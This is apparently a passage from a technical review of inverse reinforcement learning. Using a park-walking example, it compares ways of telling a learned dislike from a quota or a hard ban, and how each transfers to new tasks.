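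With a precision of one, two crossings in 100 walks fit a penalty of 7.89 minutes and a park that is always open. They fit just as well if the walker has no objection to the park and it is open on 2.04% of walks, since such a walker crosses 98.2% of the time when it is open. Mixtures fit too, such as a penalty of 7.18 minutes and a park that is open half the time. All of these explanations give the same crossing rate at stakes of 4 minutes, so observing more ordinary days cannot distinguish them.

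At stakes of 30 minutes, the three walkers cross at very different rates. The walker with the penalty of 7.89 minutes crosses on nearly 100% of days. The walker who has no objection still crosses on only 2.04%, because the park is closed on the rest. The walker with the mixture crosses on half. As the stakes rise, the penalty matters less, and the crossing rate approaches the share of days on which the park is open. Ten urgent walks would therefore help a lot in telling the first two walkers apart. The first would almost certainly cross on all ten, while the second would have an 81% chance of never crossing.

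The urgent walks should come at short notice because, as Bierlaire and colleagues point out, people can change their own constraints if they have enough time. Someone who finds the train very attractive may move nearer the station. Similarly, a walker who could save 30 minutes every day might apply to the council for a key to the park. The crossing rate would then rise with the stakes even though the walker had always obeyed the rule.

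### Other reasons for a constant rate

A crossing rate that stays at 2% whatever the stakes is strong evidence against a dislike that the tested stakes could outweigh. It is weaker evidence for a prohibition, because at least three other things could produce the same pattern.

Forgetfulness can look like prohibition. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2012) describes an agent who considers each feasible option with a fixed, unobservable probability and picks the favourite of those considered. If the park comes to the walker's mind on only 2% of mornings, raising the stakes makes no difference, even though no rule forbids the park. The paper's main result is that choice data identify both the preferences and the probabilities of attention. Its conditions on behaviour concern how removing an option affects choices, so one possible experiment is to remove the detour.

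Suppose two walkers each cross the park on 2% of days and otherwise take a detour. The first prefers the park but thinks of it on only 2% of days. The second prefers the detour but fails to think of it on 2% of days, and always has the park in mind. If the detour is closed and walkers stay at home when no route comes to mind, the first will go out on only 2% of days, while the second will cross the park every day. Closing the detour therefore separates these two, but it doesn't separate the first from a walker who obeys a ban on crossing the park on 98% of days, because both mostly stay at home. A reminder would be a simpler way to separate them, because the first walker will use the park once someone mentions it.

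A constant rate could also come from slips, as with someone who never means to enter the park but wanders in on 2% of walks. The observer can test for this by making the park the worse route. If construction inside the park made that route 4 minutes longer than the detour, a walker who used it on permitted days would almost stop doing so, and the rate would fall to about 0.04%. A walker who enters by mistake might continue at 2%. The difference depends on what causes the mistakes, since people who walk without paying attention may follow the old route for a while.

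The third explanation is that the 100 walks came from 100 different people, two of whom have no objection to the park while the other 98 would never enter it. The group's rate would then be 2% at any stakes, although nobody in it behaves randomly. Following each person over several walks would reveal this, because the same two people would keep crossing the park.

### How many levels of stakes are enough

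If the penalty, the choice precision and the availability of the park are all unknown, the observer needs at least three levels of stakes. The reason is easiest to see after turning the crossing probability upside down:

$$\frac{1}{P(s)} = \frac1a + \frac{e^{\beta\lambda}}{a}\,e^{-\beta s}.$$

This is a constant plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the stakes rise. Three levels spaced $d$ minutes apart, with crossing rates $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, give the precision directly:

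$$\frac{1/P_1-1/P_2}{1/P_2-1/P_3} = e^{\beta d}.$$

Suppose the walker crosses on 2% of days when the stakes are 4 minutes, on 20% when they are 10 and on 40% when they are 16. The reciprocals are 50, 5 and 2.5. Their successive differences are 45 and 2.5, so the ratio is $45/2.5 = 18$ and the precision is $\ln(18)/6 \approx 0.48$ per minute. Substituting the precision back gives the other two unknowns. The park is open on 42.5% of days, and the penalty is 10.2 minutes.

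If an observer had data from only the first two levels and assumed that the park was always open, a precision of 0.42 and a penalty of 13.3 minutes would fit the data perfectly. With those values, the model predicts crossings on 75% of days when the stakes are 16 minutes. The observed 40% is much too low to be explained by sampling error, even with only 100 walks at each level.

Three levels are enough only if the crossing rate differs between them by more than chance. If the rate is flat across all three, the observer learns how often the park is open but almost nothing about the penalty or the precision. The walker who has no objection and finds the park open on 2.04% of walks crosses on 2.00% of walks at stakes of 4 minutes and on 2.04% at any higher level. To learn this walker's taste, the observer would have to lower the stakes to zero, where the rate halves to 1.02%. Because the park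 is so rarely open, telling 1.02% from 2.04% reliably takes more than 2,000 walks at each level.

Each additional unknown requires at least one more level or some other source of information. An unknown rate of slips, for example, would bring the total to four. Knowing the precision from other choices reduces the total by one, and a record of when the gate was open removes the need to estimate availability.

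None of these counts allows for a penalty that changes with the stakes. People might take a rule less seriously in an emergency, or more seriously when the temptation is obvious. If the penalty can vary freely, some dislike can explain any crossing rate at any level of stakes. The stakes test therefore works only if the penalty is fixed or changes in a way the observer can specify beforehand. How closely people meet that condition is an empirical question.

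### Whether a penalty can stand in for a closed gate

Manski's model requires a lot of computation because $J$ options give $2^J-1$ possible sets, or about $2.4\times10^{24}$ for a grid of 81 cells. Transport researchers therefore looked for a way to avoid listing the sets, and in 2009 Martínez and co-workers proposed one, the constrained multinomial logit. It adds $\ln a$ to the utility of an option that is available with probability $a$, which is a penalty of $-\ln a$, as with the values from Anwar and colleagues' network.

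This is exactly right for an option that is certainly available or certainly unavailable. For anything in between, Bierlaire and colleagues show that the two models can differ widely, and that the gap grows with the attraction of the restricted option. Their formulas give these results for two options, one of which is available half the time:

| Utility advantage of the restricted option | Chosen under the two-stage model | Chosen under the penalty |
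|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 96.5% |

The bottom row matches the walker's ordinary days, with a saving of 4 minutes and a precision of one. If the park is shut half the time, nobody can cross on more than half of days, yet the penalty model predicts crossings on 96.5%. Bierlaire and colleagues call this an unwanted compensatory effect, in which a high enough utility makes up for the penalty even though crossing is impossible when the park is shut.

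The approximation is also inaccurate at low availability. A park open on 2.04% of walks gives a penalty of $-\ln 0.0204 = 3.89$ minutes, which nearly cancels the 4 minutes saved. The penalty model therefore predicts crossings on 53% of days, but the correct figure is 2%.

They also tested whether the penalty model recovers people's preferences from data. They began with 5,607 observations from a survey about a proposed high-speed train in Switzerland, in which travellers chose between a car, an ordinary train and the new one. They kept the real travel times and costs but simulated the choices, so that they knew the true preferences. Both trains were always available. The probability that the car was available fell as its journey time increased, and was one half at three hours. They varied how abruptly this probability fell, simulated 100 sets of choices for each version, and fitted both models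 to each set.

The two-stage model recovered all the parameters without detectable bias. The penalty model underestimated how much travellers minded a long journey. The true weight on each minute of travel time was −0.010, but the average estimate was −0.007 with the most gradual cut-off. The estimates improved to −0.009 with sharper cut-offs, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant with the sharpest one. That fits the two-option results, since a sharp cut-off makes the car almost certainly available or almost certainly unavailable on most trips.

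This is good evidence that a single penalty term is a poor substitute for availability when availability is uncertain. It doesn't show how real travellers choose, because the simulated travellers were built to follow the two-stage model. The test also favoured the two-stage estimator, because the researchers gave it the correct form of the availability curve and the survey supplied a wide range of journey times and costs. With 5,607 copies of the same trip, the two-stage model, like any other, could not have distinguished an unavailable option from an unattractive one.

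### A limit acts like a price that changes with the task

The walker may also be keeping to a quota, such as crossing on no more than 2% of walks. This is a limit on average cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that within any one task, every such limit has a penalty that leads to exactly the same behaviour, provided that the agent's choices are noisy in the maximum-entropy sense and some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit. Economists call this penalty the shadow price of the limit.

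The proof uses duality, a standard technique for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. For the park it takes three steps:

1. Write down what the walker maximises. With a crossing rate of $p$ and a precision of one, this is $4p + H(p)$, where $4p$ is the average time saved and $H(p)$ is the entropy, which stands for the noise in the walker's choices. The rate must satisfy $p \le 0.02$.
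2. Replace the limit with a charge of $\xi$ minutes per crossing. The walker now maximises $4p + H(p) - \xi p$ without any limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 4-\xi$.
3. Choose the charge so that the walker ends up exactly at the limit. With $p=0.02$, this gives $\xi = 4+3.89 = 7.89$.

The quota therefore has a shadow price of 7.89 minutes, which is also the penalty that MESC-IRL estimates from the same record. If the stakes are $s$ minutes instead of 4, the shadow price becomes $s + 3.89$, so at stakes of 30 minutes it is 33.89 minutes. It rises because a greater temptation requires a larger penalty to hold the walker to 2%, whereas the penalty for a dislike stays at 7.89 minutes whatever the stakes.

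A limit that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero. If the detour were more than 3.89 minutes shorter than the route through the park, the walker would cross the park on fewer than 2% of days anyway, so the quota would have no effect.

This equivalence requires noise in the choices. A walker who always took the better route would cross every day if the penalty were below 4 minutes and never if it were above. At exactly 4 minutes the two routes would be equally good, so a crossing rate of 2% would be as good as one of 70%. For the case without noise, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore claim only that the constrained solution is one of the best solutions to the penalised problem.

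Inferring the reward when the limits are already known is the opposite problem from constraint inference. In one example, an agent has two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and a rule lets it choose the better action at most 75% of the time. Without the rule, it would do so 88% of the time. An observer who ignores the rule sees odds of 3 to 1 and infers a difference in reward of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. An observer who knows the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1, because once the limit binds, the agent chooses the better action 75% of the time whether its reward is 2, 5 or 50.

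A learner that mistakes a limit for a penalty therefore does well until the task changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward guarantees the right behaviour under changed rules of movement and arbitrary limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. They also tested this on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas. A policy based on a reward learned without regard to the limits scored only 0.01 below the expert while the limits applied, but 0.59 below once they were lifted. When the same flexible form of reward was learned with knowledge of the limits, the gap after lifting them was 0.0017.

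### Ordinary and urgent trips in one record

Raising the stakes on every trip separates a dislike from a quota, but it doesn't separate a quota from a park that opens at random, because both give a crossing rate of about 2% at 4 minutes and at 30. To tell those two apart, the observer needs a period with both ordinary and urgent trips.

A walker with a quota can choose when to use it, and it makes sense to save the crossings for the days on which they are worth most. Take 1,000 walks, of which 900 have stakes of 4 minutes and 100 have stakes of 30, in random order. The quota allows 20 crossings in all. One shadow price now has to cover both kinds of trip, because a crossing uses up the same amount of quota on either. The price that brings the total to 20 is 31.4 minutes. It stops practically every ordinary crossing and lets the walker through on a fifth of urgent trips. The expected numbers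 are:

| What keeps the walker out | Crossings on 900 ordinary trips | Crossings on 100 urgent trips |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike with a price of 7.89 minutes | 18 | 100 |
| Quota of 2% over all trips | 0 | 20 |
| Park open at random on 2.04% of trips | 18 | 2 |

The walker with the quota stops crossing on ordinary days once urgent ones become common. The other two walkers don't make this change, because a fixed penalty and a locked gate don't depend on what the walker expects to need next week.

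The mixture has to contain enough urgent trips to use up the quota. If only 10 of the 1,000 trips are urgent, the quota covers all of them and leaves 10 crossings for ordinary trips. A walker with the dislike would also cross on all 10 urgent trips, and on about 20 ordinary ones. The two walkers then differ only by about 10 ordinary crossings, and a single record of this length might not be enough to tell them apart. They behave so similarly because the shadow price in this mixture is 8.6 minutes, close to the penalty that the dislike puts on a crossing.

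The comparison also assumes that the walker plans ahead and applies a single quota to all trips. Someone who allowed crossings on 2% of ordinary trips and, separately, on 2% of urgent ones would make 18 ordinary crossings and 2 urgent ones, the same as with the randomly opened park. Separate quotas therefore look the same as random exemptions in a record that contains only routes. A log of when the gate was open would help distinguish them, because under random exemptions the walker never crosses when the gate is shut.

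### Reaching a ban without observing a violation

Some methods do infer a ban from a record without crossings. They manage it by excluding dislike before they look at the data.

Chou and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if a learner treats a constraint as a penalty, it becomes unclear whether the demonstrator made a movement to avoid the penalty or to do better on the actual goal. This makes the constraint hard to carry over to tasks with other goals. They therefore assumed that the learner knows the demonstrator's cost function, which rules out any dislike missing from that function.

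Two years later, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) relaxed that assumption in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, where the program searches for the cost function and the constraint together. To test a particular place, the user adds the requirement that it is safe and checks whether any solution still explains the demonstrations. If none does, the place is guaranteed unsafe. The user then repeats the check with the requirement that the place is unsafe. If solutions exist in both cases, the program returns "unsure".

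In the park example, the program's answer depends on how strong a dislike the user considers possible. Suppose the walker always takes the best route and never crosses the park. If the user allows for a dislike equivalent to at most 3 minutes of walking, it can't outweigh the 4 minutes saved by crossing, so the program would label the park guaranteed unsafe. If the user allows for up to 10 minutes, a dislike could explain every detour, and the program would answer "unsure". "Unsure" is the correct answer for this record, and few of the later methods can give it.

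In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) tried to learn constraints without examples of violations, which can be dangerous to collect on real machines. Their method again assumes that the reward is known, and that the demonstrator earns the highest reward possible while obeying a hard constraint. They prove that, under these assumptions, any alternative that would have earned more must break the constraint at some point.

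Since nobody has carried out the alternatives, the program has to imagine them:

1. It learns from the demonstrations how the machine moves in response to its controls.
2. It takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and generates 64 variations by adding random changes to the controls.
3. It predicts the reward of each variation and of the original, and adds an estimate of the reward still to come afterwards.
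4. It keeps the variations with the higher predicted total and trains a neural network to mark them as forbidden, while a second part of the training keeps the demonstrated states allowed.

If the walker is optimal, knows the town, and has no preferences missing from the reward, one detour that adds 4 minutes would be enough to show that the walker is unable to cross. A 5-minute penalty for crossing would lead an optimal walker to make the same choice, but the method rules out that penalty by assuming the reward is already complete. Assuming perfect optimality also removes the uncertainty about choice precision. Without the assumption of a hard constraint, 100 detours would establish only that the penalty is at least 4 minutes.

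The tests support the method, though all the hidden constraints were hard and none of the experts avoided anything merely because they disliked it. In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for the best earlier method, which also received data that could include violations. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden, so the test measures the location of the forbidden area more than its size. On five simulated robots, the resulting policies spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation than those of the earlier method.

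Zhang and colleagues came close to testing the assumption about the reward when they replaced the known reward with a neural network's approximation of it. On a four-legged robot with limits on how fast its joints could turn, the number of violating steps in 1,000 rose from 15 to 89. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value reduced the number to 67. On a two-legged running robot, violations rose from 54 to 134 with the plain approximation and fell to 51 with the slopes included. Errors in the assumed reward can therefore cause errors in the inferred constraint. An unrecorded dislike is a similar but more systematic error, because it makes the nominal reward too high exactly where the demonstrator avoids going.

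## Using learned costs and constraints in new tasks

People who infer a penalty or a ban from a person's walks usually want to apply it to other tasks, such as a delivery robot's errands. Both can explain the walks equally well, but on a new task the penalty can favor a route that the ban forbids.

### Two paths and two explanations

Liu and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with two paths to a goal. The shorter path passes through a state $s^c$ and earns a reward of 10, while the longer path avoids that state and earns 9. An expert always takes the longer path. One explanation is that $s^c$ is forbidden, and another is that entering it carries a penalty of $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is any positive number. The penalty lowers the value of the shorter path to $9-\eta$, so the agent takes the longer path under either explanation.

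The new environment has the same two paths, but the longer one earns only $9-2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the rewards are:

| Environment | Through $s^c$, before the penalty | Through $s^c$, after the penalty | Around $s^c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8.5 | 9 |
| New | 10 | 8.5 | 8 |

An agent with the penalty now goes through $s^c$, because $9-\eta$ is more than $9-2\eta$. An agent with the ban still goes around it. Liu and colleagues change the reward directly, but a longer detour would have the same effect wherever each extra step reduces the reward.

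The penalty fails here because it exceeds the original difference between the paths by only $\eta$. A penalty of 5 would still have worked after this change, though any finite penalty would fail in some other environment. Small margins are common because a learner usually stops raising a penalty soon after the agent copies the expert. If the walker's detour grew until crossing the park saved 12 minutes, a model with the 7.89-minute penalty would predict crossings on 98% of days instead of 2%.

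Whether that counts as a failure depends on the expert. An expert who dislikes $s^c$ by 1.5 units would also go through it in the new environment, so the ban would force the agent into a detour that the expert no longer thinks worthwhile. If every path to the goal led through $s^c$, the ban would make the goal unreachable.

### The case for learning only penalties

Dedicated constraint methods are harder to train than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the extra difficulty is unnecessary. They start from a formula by Kim and co-workers (2023), which has three nested searches:

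$$\max_c\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_\pi\; J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c).$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the average total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The innermost search trains a policy to maximize the reward $r$ minus the weighted cost. The middle search adjusts the weight $\lambda$, and the outermost search looks for a cost function $c$ under which the demonstrator does well compared with the trained policy.

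The weight $\lambda$ and the cost appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. If the learner may multiply any cost function by a positive number, it can drop $\lambda$ and search for the product directly. That leaves two searches, and the problem becomes learning a penalty. Dropping $\lambda$ doesn't work for a network whose output must stay between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues use, because it can't represent larger multiples of its output. Hugessen and colleagues therefore let the learned cost grow.

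They tested the idea on the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark and measured violations and reward in the same way. They trained every variant five times on each robot, for 5 million steps per run. For comparison, they also ran the single-value method of Anwar and colleagues and the method that adds $\ln z$ to the reward.

Hugessen and colleagues summarised the results across all five robots with four statistics, including the mean and the median. The plain penalty learner had significantly fewer violations than the single-value method on three of the four statistics. It also generally earned more reward, though not always significantly more. They then added three modifications: a term that keeps the cost of demonstrated states near zero, separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodic resets of a network's last layer. This version was significantly better than the single-value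 method on all four statistics for reward and on three for violations. Most of the gain came from the first modification.

They also trained on demonstrations for the half-cheetah robot in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs contained a violation. Both the modified penalty learner and the single-value method kept violations near zero. The penalty learner earned more reward in each case, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

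This is reasonable evidence that a penalty learner can match a constraint learner on the task it was trained for, but weaker evidence that penalties are better. The two methods used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and when Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the constraint method with their own algorithm, none of the six settings they tried worked consistently. They also left out VICRL, which had broken fewer constraints than the single-value method in most of the benchmark's tests. They accept that they cannot call penalties strictly better.

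The experiments don't address the survey's example, because each robot had the same reward, dynamics and forbidden region in training and testing. A penalty just large enough for the training task would therefore pass the test.

### One learned cost, three instructions

Hugessen and colleagues argue that the cost they learn differs only in scale from the one a constraint method would learn, so an engineer can reuse it as a constraint and find a new weight for a new task. Liu and colleagues are less optimistic, pointing out that separating the cost from the penalty requires the original weight, and that finding this weight amounts to solving the constrained problem after all.

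For a hard constraint, the scale doesn't matter, because a cost of zero stays zero whatever the weight. For a limit above zero, the engineer can use the demonstrator's average cost, measured in the learned units. The walker's learned cost is 7.89 minutes per crossing, and the walker crosses on 2% of days, so the average is about 0.16 minutes per day.

The engineer still has to decide whether to treat the learned cost of 7.89 minutes as a dislike, a quota or a prohibition, since it is compatible with all three. Suppose crossing the park saves 12 minutes in the new task, and the robot chooses with the walker's precision of one per minute. If the robot treats the cost as a dislike and subtracts 7.89 minutes from its reward for each crossing, it will cross on 98% of days. If it has a quota and must keep its average cost within 0.16 minutes, it will cross on 2%. If the limit is zero, which amounts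 to a prohibition, it will never cross.

### What explicit constraints require and guarantee

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares penalty learning and constraint learning mathematically. Both learners are given the nominal reward. The penalty learner searches for a correction to this reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. The constraint learner searches for a cost function under which the expert is optimal among agents that obey the cost limit.

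Learning constraints is harder than learning penalties because an expert may leave an action unused for two reasons. The action might earn less reward than what the expert does, which needs no constraint to explain it, or it might earn more, in which case the learner infers that it is forbidden. To tell these cases apart, the constraint learner has to estimate how much reward each unused action would have added, which the penalty learner doesn't need to do.

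Yue and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples each learner needs. Ignoring other constants, the bound for the constraint learner is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 10,000. This is consistent with the experience of Hugessen and colleagues that constraint methods are harder to train, but upper bounds don't prove that a constraint learner always needs more data.

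The extra work of learning a separate cost function helps in a new environment. Yue and colleagues prove that different rewards or rules of movement can offset a learned reward correction, as in the survey's example, whereas a transferred cost function preserves safety where the critical regions of the two environments overlap.

The condition about overlap matters because the definition allows a cost above the expert's own only on actions that would have earned more than the expert's behaviour. For example, if a lawn with a "keep off the grass" sign was never a shortcut in the original town, the constraint learner assigns it no extra cost. The robot will therefore walk across the lawn if it becomes a shortcut in another town.

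Like the method of Zhang and colleagues, this one assumes that any unused action with a higher nominal reward breaks a constraint. If the expert merely disliked the action, the proof would guarantee compliance with a constraint that doesn't exist.

Yue and colleagues observe that most earlier work applied inferred constraints only in the environment where the learner had found them. MESC-IRL's transfer experiment did use new grids, but the learner received new demonstrations there.

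### Constraints that depend on how the machine moves

A ban inferred from behaviour can include a safety margin that depends on the demonstrator's equipment. Liu and colleagues describe the ban on $s^c$ as independent of the rules of movement, which is true of a written ban but not of an inferred ban that includes such a margin.

A car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s² needs $20^2/(2\times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. A careful driver never gets closer than 25 metres to a wall at that speed, so a learner that watches the driver may learn that being any closer at that speed is forbidden, although the only true rule is not to hit the wall. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 50 metres. A car 30 metres from the wall at the same speed would satisfy the learned constraint but be certain to crash. With better brakes, the learned constraint would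 be stricter than necessary.

A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a machine can no longer avoid failure. Qadri and co-workers titled a 2025 paper *Your learned constraint is secretly a backward reachable tube*.

A control barrier function is a tool from control theory for keeping a machine out of this set. It assigns each state a number that is positive where the machine can still stay safe and zero at the edge, and the controller may choose only actions that keep the number from becoming negative. Hugessen and colleagues mention several methods that learn such functions from expert data and note that these methods need a known or learned model of how the machine moves. Needing a model is a disadvantage during training, but an engineer who has one could recompute the margin for a wet road if the underlying rule about the wall is known separately.

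Barrier functions also start by dividing states into safe and unsafe. Two drivers may leave the same gap to a wall, one out of nervousness and the other because they need the full distance to stop.

### A safe set from several demonstrators

So far, the learner has had to know what the demonstrator wanted. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) dropped this requirement by using several demonstrators with different goals. In its example, one driver at a road junction wants to turn left and another right. The learner doesn't know either driver's reward, but it assumes that both obey the same limits on average cost and that these costs are weighted sums of known features.

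Suppose two people both respect a set of average limits. Someone who flips a coin each morning to decide whose habits to copy will respect them too, because each of this person's average costs lies between those of the other two. The same is true for any mixture of any number of safe demonstrators. The method of Lindner and colleagues, called CoCoRL, uses this fact in three steps:

1. Compute the average feature counts for each demonstrator.
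2. Find the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their mixtures, and describe its edges as cost limits.
3. Given a new reward, train a policy that earns as much as possible within those limits.

Every policy inside the hull is safe, but CoCoRL also rejects many safe policies outside it. Suppose the true limits allow walkers to cross the park on up to 2% of days and the market square on up to 10%. One demonstrator crosses only the park, on 2% of days, and another crosses only the square, on 10%. An even mixture of the two crosses the park on 1% of days and the square on 5%, which lies inside the hull. A walker who crosses the park on 2% of days and the square on 10% also respects both limits, but that combination lies outside the hull, so CoCoRL rejects it until some demonstrator has shown it.

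Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe. For any policy outside the hull, there are some rewards and limits under which every demonstrator behaved optimally and that policy breaks a limit. If every demonstrator crosses the park on between 1% and 2% of days, the hull excludes policies that cross more often. It also excludes a policy that never crosses, because the learner can't rule out a limit on taking the detour.

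### Why the shared penalties failed

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three methods that learn penalties. The first infers a separate reward for each demonstrator and adds the average of these rewards to the new task's reward. The second splits each demonstrator's reward into an individual part and a shared penalty and learns both at once. The third has an advantage over CoCoRL because it is given each demonstrator's true reward and has to learn only the shared penalty.

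Even this penalty learner can't always succeed. Suppose two walkers always choose their best available option but may cross a park on at most 2% of days. Crossing saves one of them 4 minutes and the other 30. The shadow price of the quota rises with the time saved, so it is 4 minutes for the first walker and 30 for the second, and no single penalty fits both. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that a shared penalty need not exist, even when the learner knows all the rewards.

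They also prove that a penalty can fail with only one demonstrator. Under a limit on average cost, every optimal policy may mix choices, such as crossing on exactly 2% of days. If the agent chooses without noise, a penalty that makes this mixture optimal makes crossing every day just as good, so the agent has no reason to respect the limit.

The experiments are consistent with these results. Lindner and colleagues first used random ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and limits on how often agents could visit 10 of the cells. They tested each method on the original kind of task, on tasks with new goals, and on grids with new dynamics, where 20% of moves were random during training and none were during testing. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL stayed within the limits in all three settings. The penalty learners, including the one that was given the rewards, did not do so consistently in any setting.

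A fourth comparison method stored the demonstrators' policies and picked the best one for each new reward. It performed exactly as well as CoCoRL before the rules of movement changed, but became unsafe afterward. Copying an action is safe only if it has the same consequences as before. CoCoRL instead limits the feature counts that result from the agent's actions, so the agent can find new actions that satisfy those limits.

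In one driving simulator test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to drive straight across the junction. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both tests, but it stood still before the junction when it couldn't find a policy inside its safe set. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. The penalty learners usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They broke the limits much more often when the reward changed, and Lindner and colleagues suggest this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

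These are real transfer tests, unlike those of Hugessen and colleagues, and they are good evidence that a penalty is a poor substitute for a limit in a new task. But all the simulated demonstrators followed limits. If they had shared a fixed dislike instead, a single penalty could have described them all, and CoCoRL could have made mistakes. Suppose two walkers will each walk up to 8 extra minutes to avoid the park, and crossing it saves one of them 4 minutes and the other 30. The first never crosses and the second always does, so the hull includes every crossing rate from 0 to 100%. A robot that could save 5 minutes by crossing would then do so every day, although both walkers would go around in that case.

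CoCoRL can't separate dislike from prohibition because it doesn't model why a demonstrator avoids something. For some purposes this doesn't matter. Lindner and colleagues also prove that with enough optimal demonstrators, CoCoRL will find the best safe policy for a new reward if that reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. If every demonstrator dislikes a muddy park, rewards from that distribution include the dislike, and avoiding the park is the right behaviour. But a delivery robot's reward includes no dislike of mud, so the learned constraints could make it avoid the park unnecessarily.

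### Several tasks with known rewards

A learner that knows the reward for each task can also look for one cost function that explains all of them. Kim and co-workers studied this multi-task problem in 2023. Their three-part formula extends to it by summing the gaps between demonstrator and trained policy over all tasks, with the same cost $c$ throughout and a weight $\lambda_i$ that can differ for each task $i$.

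In the example of the two walkers with a quota, a cost of 1 per crossing fits both walkers if its weight is 4 for one and 30 for the other, whereas a single shared weight fits neither. The weights therefore help identify the kind of avoidance. If one weight fits tasks with very different stakes, the demonstrators behave as if each crossing carried a fixed penalty, but if the weights have to rise with the stakes, a limit is more likely. In the comparison by Lindner and colleagues, the penalty learner that knew the rewards used one shared penalty, so its failure could serve as a test of which kind of avoidance is present.

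Observing more tasks also prevents some unnecessary bans. Someone who walks only to the station gives no information about the streets beyond it, but a second person who walks to the hospital will use some of those streets and so show that they are allowed. Places that nobody visits on any task may still be banned unnecessarily. And if people dislike something that the known rewards leave out, that dislike still becomes part of the inferred rule.

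### Sorting demonstrators by preference

MOCI, the method from *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (May 2026), learns preferences for each group of demonstrators along with bans that all groups share. It starts without group labels for the demonstrators, so it estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each group, updates the groups' preferences using those probabilities, adds bans, and repeats.

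MOCI assumes that individuals have different preferences but share the same constraints. A cell that grass-lovers avoid but rock-lovers use is therefore not forbidden to everyone. According to the paper, MOCI bans a cell only if the ban makes the demonstrations more likely in all groups at once. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, banning a cell that nobody visited can never make the demonstrations less likely, so only the threshold for the size of the improvement can separate forbidden cells from unpopular ones.

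An experiment in the appendix suggests that the sorting does little to help find the bans. When MOCI treated both types of expert as one group, it found 94% of the forbidden cells instead of 95%, and 86% of its bans were correct instead of 87%. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. Using two groups explained the demonstrations slightly better, though.

In a comparison on a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. Guessing one half for every cell would give 0.25, so neither baseline did better than that. Both baselines assume a single known reward, which doesn't suit a mixture of people with different tastes. The comparison therefore shows more about that assumption than about how well MOCI separates dislikes from bans. The tests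 also used the same grid for learning and evaluation, and none applied the inferred bans to a new task.

### A dislike that everyone shares

Using several demonstrators helps when they behave differently. If all of them are subject to the same rules and one crosses the park on purpose, the park isn't forbidden. But if nobody crosses, they may all be obeying a rule or may all dislike the same thing.

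Suppose 20 people walk through the town, some preferring shady streets and others preferring shops. The park is muddy, and each person dislikes crossing it as much as 12 extra minutes of walking. Crossing it would save each person 4 minutes. With a choice precision of one per minute, each walk has about a 0.03% chance of crossing the park. If everyone takes five walks, there is a 97% chance that none of the 100 walks crosses it.

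CoCoRL would then put every policy that crosses the park outside its safe set. A multi-task learner whose known rewards don't mention mud would infer a constraint. MOCI could explain the avoidance with a negative weight on parks in each group, but it could still ban the park as well, and in the paper's own test with water it inferred both a negative weight and a ban. Yet all 20 people would almost certainly walk through the mud on a day when crossing saved 30 minutes.

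Adding another 20 people with different tastes but the same 4 minutes at stake would hardly help. As with a single walker, the learner needs to observe a choice with higher stakes, in this case by someone who has much more to gain by crossing.

Assuming that everyone follows the same rules can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the park is closed to the public, but one of the 20 people is a gardener with a key who crosses every day. MOCI would remove the park from its list of possible bans after the gardener's first visit. CoCoRL would include daily crossings in its safe set, and a robot using that set could be allowed to cross as often as the gardener does.

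The paper on MOCI proposes cancer treatment as a future use, because patients share clinical guidelines and toxicity limits but differ in how they weigh longer survival against side effects. Mistaking a universal dislike for a rule could do real harm there. Suppose every patient in the records avoided a drug because it had severe side effects and would have extended their life by only a few weeks. A method that looks for rules among the options nobody chose might infer that the guidelines forbid the drug, and then withhold it from a patient who could gain ten years.

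## How people treat their own limits when the stakes rise

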